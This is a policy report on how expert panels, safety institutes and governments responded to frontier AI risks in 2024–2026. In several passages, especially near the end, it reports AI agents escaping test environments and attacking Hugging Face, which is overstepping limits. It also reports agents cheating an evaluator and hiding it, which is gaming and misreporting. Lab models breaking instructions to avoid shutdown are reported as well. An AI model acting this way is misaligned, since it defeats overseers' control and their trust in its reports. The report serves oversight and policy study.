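In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, with some races still undecided, according to Novak in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. From January 2027 they will chair the committees and can summon officials, demand the unpublished framework and ask why CAISI stopped publishing. They can also put money for CAISI into spending bills.

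Passing a law will be harder. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so most AI legislation will still need Trump's signature. The bill most likely to pass is a modest one that would write CAISI into law. The House science committee approved it in June, before the elections, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, and its sponsor is a Republican.

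Two days after the elections, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate prosecutions and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is meant to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Its remit includes much less about what the models might do on their own.

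On 3 December members of Clayton's task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the voluntary accord that the companies had signed in September. They agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
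| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

This is the task force's most concrete result so far. When the companies signed the accord, the administration had not said how it would check on them. Now there are promises specific enough for a journalist to check on New Year's Day, and the second promise addresses the kind of failure that led to the visa applications. But the companies will choose and pay their auditors, and CNA's report mentions no requirement to publish the auditors' findings and no penalty for a missed date. The companies might have taken several of these steps anyway, since Altman and Amodei were already promoting outside evaluators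 before the meeting.

### What California took from its experts

California is the clearest American case of advice on frontier AI becoming law. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to prepare for a full shutdown, submit to yearly audits and face lawsuits over serious harm. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size instead of by how people used them. The same day, he said he would work with a group of experts to find a better approach.

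Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the state's supreme court. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. They took no position on any bill. In July Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a much smaller bill mostly about protecting whistleblowers and planning a public computing centre. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

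| Subject | What the experts advised | What SB 53 requires | What the vetoed bill had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Tell the public about safety practices, security and tests before release | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it; every frontier developer publishes a report with each new model | Published safety plans |
| Outside checks | Encourage independent testing and protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith | Large developers disclose how far outsiders took part; no compulsory audit and no protection for researchers | Yearly independent audits |
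| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Developers report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report too | Reports within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report serious risks even if no one broke a law, and consider including contractors | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks; leaves out contractors | Protected employees and contractors |
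| Who is covered | Don't rely on one measure, be wary of thresholds based on the size of the company, and keep them up to date | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue; yearly review | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million |

SB 53 follows the experts' advice closely on openness and incidents, partly on whistleblowers, and hardly at all on outside checks. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. They also used company revenue to decide who faces the strictest duties, although the experts had advised against such thresholds. The revenue threshold was a practical choice because it spared start-ups and reduced opposition.

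The group does better than any of the federal bodies on the four tests for a single decision. Its report preceded the July amendments. The split between compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public is fairly specific, and the vetoed bill lacked it. Wiener and Newsom both credited the report, though each had something to gain, since Wiener needed the governor's signature and Newsom needed a reason to sign a bill after vetoing the last one.

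The main reason for doubt is in the table's last column, which shows that Wiener had already proposed safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection in 2024, so the experts did not introduce them. The politics had also changed. On 1 July 2025, eight days before Wiener announced his amendments, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against barring states from regulating AI. Anthropic later endorsed the bill. The experts' most likely contribution was to show which parts of the old bill a cautious governor could accept. They shifted the argument from shutdowns and lawsuits to disclosure, and gave Newsom a respectable basis for a compromise. This made a law more likely, but also made it weaker than the bill he had vetoed.

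SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions. The law calls a risk catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than mass death. One of its most useful provisions requires large developers to regularly send the emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. AISI's directors think danger may appear first in internal use.

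California's law, however, requires companies to report only a narrow set of incidents. Most involve death or injury, and the rest involve serious signs of danger, such as a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. Twenty unprocessed visa applications would probably not qualify. Clayton's task force wants to hear about cases like that at once, but it has no law requiring companies to report them.

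The federal government could also take California to court. Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in January 2026 the department announced a unit to do this. A new task force in the department will take over the unit's work. If it challenged SB 53 and won, companies would lose a legal duty to disclose catastrophic risks before Congress had replaced it.

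## What have the EU's scientific panel and the institutes in other countries achieved?

The EU's expert panel has helped write questions that OpenAI and Anthropic are legally required to answer. Institutes in Asia, Canada and Australia have mostly produced guides, research and tests that nobody has to act on. An international network has helped several of them learn how to test AI models, but it has not given their governments a common policy.

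### How experts can raise an alarm in the EU

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. They advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Much of their work is ordinary advice, for example on how to evaluate models. Their unusual power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model that the AI Office must consider by a deadline. The procedure comes from the act itself, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, and from the more detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

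1. Some members suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it is capable enough to fall under the act's strictest rules. They can start preparing an alert without the AI Office's permission.
2. A majority of the panel votes for the alert. With 60 members, that means at least 31.
3. The panel sends the AI Office the facts, its reasons and a contact at the company, through a secure channel.
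4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. It can ask the panel for more information first, and the two weeks do not begin until the alert is complete.
5. The AI Office either closes the alert or, after informing a board of national representatives, uses its powers. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, or ask the company to reduce the risk.
6. If it acts, a lead expert and two other panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

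In an extreme case, the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the German trade magazine etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the "high impact capabilities" that justify this classification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The developer of a model classified this way must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents.

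The panel can therefore force the AI Office to make a decision, but not to act. The Office does not have to give reasons when it closes an alert, although it must when it turns down the panel's request for information. Requiring reasons for closing an alert would take little work and would make it harder for the Office to ignore a warning quietly.

Access to evidence is a bigger problem. To request confidential documents from a company, the panel needs the support of at least a third of its members, and the AI Office must agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the lead expert and the other contributors to that task, normally three people in total, may read the documents. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of those voters might have to trust colleagues about evidence they have not seen. Restricting access this way protects trade secrets but makes an early alert less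 likely.

The pay rules also favour the AI Office's priorities over the panel's own. Experts are paid for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The AI Office also helps run the panel's secretariat. The panel is better protected from industry influence, since members must not work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence.

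### The panel's first six months

The European Commission appointed 60 experts to the EU's scientific panel on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The experts chose as their chair Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked with Toby Ord on the British proposals of 2021.

Some observers had expected national quotas to weaken the panel. At least four-fifths of its members must come from EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of these countries should normally have at least one member. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone who understood the most advanced models. Zenner wanted people who had experience of finding dangers in models while working outside the companies that make them.

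The quotas probably kept some specialists out, but the panel still includes people who know the subject. The European Commission lists Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who both founded organisations that test AI models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the 60 members. Eleven members come from outside the quota countries, one fewer than the rules allow.

No qualified alert from the panel has become public. The panel may have sent one in confidence, since the rules let the Commission withhold opinions that contain business secrets. Its visible influence so far has come through ordinary advice.

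On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* on the legal news site Mondaq. Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe their security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. More than 30 other companies had to explain what they do about copyright and training data.

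Those requests did not establish what had happened when AI agents broke out of their tests during the summer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO.

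On 9 October Virkkunen called the panel to a special meeting about loss of control and recursive self-improvement. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. A complete list would show whether the cases reported in newspapers were exceptions.

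This is instrumental influence on a small scale. The advice came before the questions, and the Commission credits it. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* attributes the requests themselves to the experts' advice. But the AI Office had already used the same power in August, and the incidents were front-page news, so it would very likely have questioned the two companies anyway. The experts may have made the questions sharper, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without seeing an earlier draft.

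### From questions to penalties

In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had asked for information and were assessing the replies.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine could start a dispute between governments.

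The companies may argue that the AI Act did not apply. According to Punto Informatico, some lawyers think it covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Even if the official is right, this rule is weak protection against loss of control, because the law would start to apply only after the developer had lost control. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader argument that the escapes could show the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office could examine how companies handle dangerous models before anything escapes. The panel can advise on whether a test was reasonably safe, but judges may have to decide what the act covers.

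The AI Office also wants to rely less on companies' own accounts, so it is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. This would answer a criticism from 2024, when the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* argued that the AI Office was not really a safety institute, because it was mainly a regulator and still had no head of its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. The think tank suggested leaving risk assessment to a separate scientific institution. That would keep testers apart from the officials who impose fines, but the AI Office would then depend on others to check a company's answers.

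### Seven other institutes

The AI safety institutes of other countries are much smaller, and governments have given them very different jobs. Their budgets and staff numbers have often changed, so the table shows how each began.

| Country | Founded | Initial money and staff | Legal basis | A concrete output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Budget unclear; many members part-time | Government decision | Guides to evaluating AI systems and attacking their safeguards, 2024 |
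| Singapore | May 2024, in a research centre from 2022 | S$50 million for the original centre | Government decision | Led the network's tests in ten languages |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Government decision | Helps fund research on keeping AI under control |
| South Korea | November 2024 | About 30 researchers planned | AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | Helped test a model from the Korean company Kakao |
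| India | January 2025 | Draws on existing universities and the national AI programme | Government decision | Research on deepfakes and bias |
| China | February 2025 | Draws on existing laboratories and universities | None; an association, not a state agency | A member laboratory's framework for frontier risks |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million | Government decision | Australian researchers joined the network's tests before it opened |

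South Korea's institute has the strongest legal basis. The country's AI Basic Act provides for an institute and requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce the risks. But the National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, so the institute's research can hardly have shaped it.

*Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, published by Digital Watch, listed support for the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among the activities of Canada's institute. The bill died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended, which left the institute with no new law to advise on, though it could still fund research.

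Japan's institute has done more on standards. It worked with America's NIST to compare Japanese guidelines for AI businesses with the American framework for managing AI risk, so that a company following one can see what the other adds. It also published its own testing guides within months of opening. All of this guidance is voluntary.

According to Digital Watch, many of the institute's members, including some leaders, work there part-time while keeping jobs in industry. They bring recent experience that a small public body could not easily afford, but they also have a stake in what the guides recommend. Akiko Murakami, the institute's director, acknowledged in 2024 that AI changes too quickly for ordinary performance targets and wanted other ways to measure success. One useful measure would be how often companies change their systems after following the guides.

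None of the outputs in the table is a binding law, standard or procurement rule. A ministry could still turn one of these guides into a rule by requiring its suppliers to follow it.

### Which of them work on catastrophe?

Canada's institute joined AISI in the Alignment Project, which bears directly on catastrophic risk because it funds research into making AI systems behave as people intend. This is a sensible choice for a small institute, because researchers can study the problem without a company's permission to test its newest model. But the results may take years, and developers may not use them.

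South Korea's institute contributed questions about weapons and security to the test of Kakao's model. Japan's institute shares the British and American concern about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Centre for Future Generations, but it also covers disinformation, data and social effects. Singapore's institute has concentrated on whether models work reliably and safely in Asian languages. India's priorities are bias, deepfakes and AI that suits local conditions. These problems are real, but solving them might not make a catastrophe less likely.

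China's AI Safety and Development Association takes catastrophic risk seriously. Andrew Yao, one of the leading computer scientists behind it, has publicly warned about extreme risks from AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member, published a framework in July 2025 with warning levels for cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. The laboratory deserves more credit for the framework than the association does. The association mainly gives foreign institutes someone in China to talk to. This contact may be valuable because China has frontier developers that no Western institute can require to submit a model, though the association has no legal power to require it either.

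Australia's institute is too new to judge by its results. The bodies in India and China, the world's two most populous countries, do not belong to the international network, which is the main forum for comparing tests.

### Three joint tests

Governments agreed to form the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. According to the AI Security Institute, the members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the San Francisco meeting, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes used for fraud. Such content was already a problem for all the members, most of which had no frontier developer.

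American, British and Singaporean testers ran a pilot before the meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. They found that small differences in method, and in how testers had optimised the model to run, could affect the results.

This matters whenever a government ties a rule to a score. Suppose two countries require extra safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks, and testers get 48 per cent in one country and 53 per cent in the other because they gave the model slightly different instructions. Only the second country would require the safeguards, and the developer could fairly complain that the difference had nothing to do with how dangerous the model is.

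In early 2025 Singapore led a larger exercise with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The participants tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and tricks for getting round safeguards. Both people and an AI system then graded the answers.

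The strength of the models' safeguards depended on the language and the type of harm. The AI grader's agreement with the human graders also varied, so a government that relied on automatic grading could misjudge a model's safeguards in its country's language. A safeguard that works only in English offers little protection, because users can translate their requests into other languages. Institutes with speakers of many languages can find such gaps more easily than a laboratory in California, which is a good reason to have more than two or three institutes.

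In mid-2025 the same group tested AI agents, which can use software and take actions as well as answer questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The group used tasks from public collections and focused on how to run such tests rather than on comparing models. That was reasonable, since its members had little experience with agents, but the exercise gave ministers few findings to act on. The published lists of participants in the language and agent exercises do not include the American institute.

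The network has worked mostly on the quality of the measurements. None of the three was a joint review of an unreleased frontier model, like the one AISI and the American institute did of OpenAI's o1.

### A network without "safety"

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) that Britain's AISI became the network's coordinator and described the change as a "re-focus". A press release from DSIT (2025), the British ministry then responsible for AISI, presented the network as a way to build trust in AI and unlock its benefits.

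Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. Governments can also agree more easily on how to measure a danger than on how much of it to accept. The new name probably helped keep the United States, home to most of the leading developers, involved. But it gives members less reason to discuss what to do if a measurement is alarming.

American officials have had a good deal of influence on this narrower work. CAISI hosted members in San Diego that December to discuss automated evaluations. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on the subject. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting in Seoul, where members continued the work.

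In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the result, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which refers to the American draft. It is meant for outside organisations that are starting to test AI models. These organisations will probably begin with automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. Such evaluations are easy to repeat and compare, but the language exercise had already shown that the grader can be wrong.

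A sceptic could still call the coordination nominal, because the network can't order its members to test anything or stop a company from releasing a model. The Centre for Future Generations observed in 2024 that each government was free to decide what promoting safe AI meant and how its institute should work. The record on thresholds supports this view. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments and companies promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 was supposed to confirm them but ended without a common set.

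The members have run the same tests, compared results and written down what they learned, all of which an institute with a small budget can use, so it would be wrong to say that they only hold meetings. But the sceptic has the better case on access to models. Britain coordinates the network and the United States belongs to it, yet in September 2026 AISI still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

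## What have international panels and reports on AI achieved?

International panels have given governments a common account of what advanced AI can do and how people might lose control of it. No government appears to have restricted an AI company because of a panel's work. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has avoided close involvement with both main panels. Calls for a stronger body have so far led only to a statement by 22 leaders.

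### Summarise, inspect or build

Supporters of an international body disagree about what it should do. The most modest plan is a panel that, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would summarise research and leave decisions to governments. Two efforts of this kind already exist: the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in full in 2025, and a scientific panel that the United Nations created the same year.

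In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. They cannot punish a country that has, but the agency can report it to the UN Security Council.

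Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü (2026) had drawn on similar precedents four days earlier in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, which argues that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland who compared AI to the advent of the nuclear age when she chaired The Elders, a group of former leaders that has wanted an international AI safety body since May 2023. Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

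The precedents partly support their case. Üzümcü's old organisation has verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that its members declared. But Syria's declaration was incomplete, and no member has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another. By November Robinson was also calling for companies to pause, telling Irish radio that AI had "gone far enough", according to The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*.

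AI would be harder to inspect than uranium. GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late* points out that software is easier to copy or steal than a physical asset, and that the same system can have civilian and military uses. Inspectors could count chips instead, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites an estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China another 15 per cent. Inspectors would therefore have few countries to watch, but neither government signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. Even if the countries that signed had all the remaining computing power, inspectors allowed into only those countries would see a tenth of the total.

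The third idea is a joint research laboratory. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes one in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. The proposed treaty combines all three ideas, as it would also create a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, and a way to settle disputes.

Scientists in a joint laboratory could study advanced models without a company's permission, and governments that shared the results might feel less pressure to race each other. But the laboratory would have to spend as much as the largest companies to keep up with them. It would also be another frontier developer that would need outside inspection.

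The treaty's designers would let a core group of countries start and others join later. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an essay from the National University of Singapore, recommends a similar start for an international agency because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". A small group can move sooner, but for an inspectorate, the number of members matters less than whether they include the United States and China.

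### How experts write the *International AI Safety Report*

The governments at the Bletchley summit in 2023 commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain still does much to keep it going. AISI provides the secretariat together with Mila, the Montreal research institute that the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, founded. Bengio and colleagues describe how they produced the 2026 edition:

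1. About 30 writers drafted the text under Bengio's leadership, and outside specialists commented on early drafts.
2. The writers sent a combined draft to the advisory panel that governments and international organisations had nominated.
3. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies also commented. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.
4. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio took final responsibility.

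A government's nominee can object to a sentence but cannot block it. No one has to sign the text, which carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of any individual contributor or supporting government. Disagreement mostly appears as a range of possibilities, such as the three paths Bengio and colleagues describe for AI progress up to 2030. For the 2026 edition, they also used forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters.

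This process lets the writers keep an unwelcome finding that a delegate would have struck from a climate summary. But it also gives governments less of a stake in the findings, because none has formally agreed to them.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for cases where nobody has a clear way to regain control. In February 2026 they judged that existing AI systems could not yet cause this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working independently. AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, compared with tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier.

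The reassuring part of that judgement depends on tests that models can increasingly recognise or game. Within months there was also reason to doubt it, because OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI regained control, so the attack does not prove the judgement wrong, but anyone who took it to mean that action could wait a few years should have reconsidered.

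### Who used it and who stayed away

Ministers have praised the report more visibly than they have acted on it. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, each wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. Narayan stressed that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and help people adopt it. Vaishnaw singled out "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises a certain safeguard if its model reaches a certain ability, but also stressed fair access to computing power and data. Neither foreword mentions a law or budget resulting from the report.

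The United States nominated an official to advise on the report's 2025 edition but is not among the governments listed in 2026, though China is. The report still had access to American expertise, because American researchers took part and American companies reviewed drafts. But it lost a link to the government that could most easily require those companies to act.

The report's clearest influence so far is on vocabulary. Its term "evidence dilemma" reappears in the UN panel's first report as a central problem for policymakers. This is conceptual influence, but the two bodies are connected, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel.

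### The temporary body behind the UN panel

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. It closed after publishing *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. The report recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build countries' expertise, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office inside the UN.

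Supporters of a stronger institution had hoped for more. A few months earlier, in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, Robinson had looked forward to "bold and ambitious recommendations" on an international safety body from the advisers. The advisers did not recommend an inspectorate, although they thought governments might need a body with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew.

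Governments created the scientific panel and the dialogue in a single resolution in August 2025. The other five ideas have made less progress. The UN now has an office for digital and emerging technologies, but AI is only part of its work. At the launch of the panel's first report in July 2026, Guterres was still promising to set out proposals for helping countries build their capacity to deal with AI (UN, 2026).

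The new panel closely resembles the one the advisers designed. They proposed a yearly report, quarterly digests on how AI could serve development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The panel must report every year and may publish briefs on any subject it considers necessary, but it has no quarterly schedule. The advisers also wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but so far it meets once a year.

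It is unclear how much credit the advisers deserve for the panel. The UN's *FAQ* says that the panel builds on their recommendations and on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in 2024. But the Compact already promised a panel and a dialogue, and governments adopted it only days after the advisers published their final report, so they must have negotiated those promises before reading the report. The advisers' interim report of December 2023 had called for regular scientific assessments and may have influenced the negotiations, but so may the many other people who had suggested copying the climate panel.

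The advisory body probably had instrumental influence on UN institutions rather than on AI companies. The two recommendations that governments adopted most fully were among the least demanding, since they require governments only to listen and talk.

### How the UN chose forty experts

The UN advertised for panel members in September and October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres chose 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

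The previous year, Dhar had celebrated in the magazine article *The U.N.’s AI Turning Point* that 193 countries had "chosen to act together". The General Assembly had adopted the resolution creating the panel by consensus, but the United States later voted against the list of members and lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side.

The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN cannot review or change their findings. They must disclose conflicts of interest but, unlike members of the EU's scientific panel, may work for AI companies. This gives the panel direct knowledge of the industry but makes it look less independent. Its co-chairs are Bengio, a prominent campaigner for AI safety, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who has supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Governments that oppose AI regulation may use the co-chairs' views as a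 reason to dismiss the panel's evidence, though those views do not make it wrong.

The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI and to findings that are "policy-relevant" but do not prescribe policy. The military exclusion probably made the panel acceptable to more governments, but it also leaves out dangers that a body on existential risk would want to study, such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Military and non-military uses are hard to separate for cyberattacks, because the same model can find software flaws for a bank, a criminal or an army.

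| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Who has the last word on the text | Bengio, as chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Subject | Risks from the most advanced general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
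| American government's position | Not listed as nominating an adviser in 2026 | Voted against the members |

### The first UN report and the Geneva dialogue

The panel's 40 members, who had not worked together before, first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report within four months, on 1 July. They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also warned that most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess frontier models for themselves.

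Some of its most concrete evidence concerned cyberattacks. One advanced model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers of the Firefox browser, who used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month, fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of such models. Defenders benefited in both cases, but an attacker with the same model could have found the flaws first.

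The report covers loss of control alongside many other subjects, including jobs, mental health, children's safety and minority languages. A translation system rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. An error like that can kill a patient today, and governments without an AI industry have good reason to care about it. The report's breadth helps explain why so many of these governments support the panel, but a minister interested only in catastrophe has to search for the relevant pages.

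Guterres told governments at the launch, "Do not wait." A few days later they met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presented its findings on the first of two days. UN staff had spent six months preparing the meeting and had collected more than 1,500 written submissions, according to a UN (2026) announcement. Safety was one of four themes, alongside opportunities, unequal access and human rights.

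The dialogue gave the report an audience but did little else with it, because the dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce anything. Egriselda López, a co-chair, described the dialogue to UN News (2026) as the UN's first platform for discussing how to govern AI. No government appears to have announced a new rule there because of the report. Guterres used part of his speech to demand a ban on "killer robots", according to Common Dreams. The panel is not allowed to study that subject. According to Mila, the panel's next annual report will inform the dialogue's next session, in New York in May 2027.

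### A brief on the Hugging Face attack

On 21 September 2026 the panel released *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a short study of the attack on Hugging Face. Between May and July, with no person directing the individual steps, OpenAI's agents had got round restrictions on their network access, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating.

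The panel explains how training could produce such behaviour. Developers train an agent by rewarding it for a high score. If the agent finds a way to score well without doing the task, the reward reinforces this cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the scoring itself. A more capable agent can find more loopholes and may be better at hiding that it has used them.

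Bengio said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious worry is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety rules. Better-sealed test environments would fix the first problem, but the second would require different training, and nobody yet knows a reliable method.

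The brief defines loss of control more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report*. It requires only that people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system, even if they might regain control later. The attack looks like at least a small, temporary case under the brief's definition, but not under the report's stricter one. A government that tied emergency powers to the term would have to choose between the two definitions, even though Bengio helped lead both documents.

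The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, but leaves decision-makers to choose among them. It relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR, and other research because it has no right to inspect a company's records. AI laboratories and safety institutes can decline to engage with the panel, though Guterres encouraged them to do so, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

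### Twenty-two signatures

The Finnish-Norwegian call came out on the same day as the brief. Its signatories came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, and from the European Commission. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents.

The panel deserves little credit for the call. Its brief appeared too late to have inspired the call. The July report could have, but the only warnings the call mentions are from leading scientists and executives, and Støre said he was responding to concerns from people at AI companies. The call also mentions AI systems that had evaded safeguards and broken into real systems, but newspapers had been reporting those incidents for weeks.

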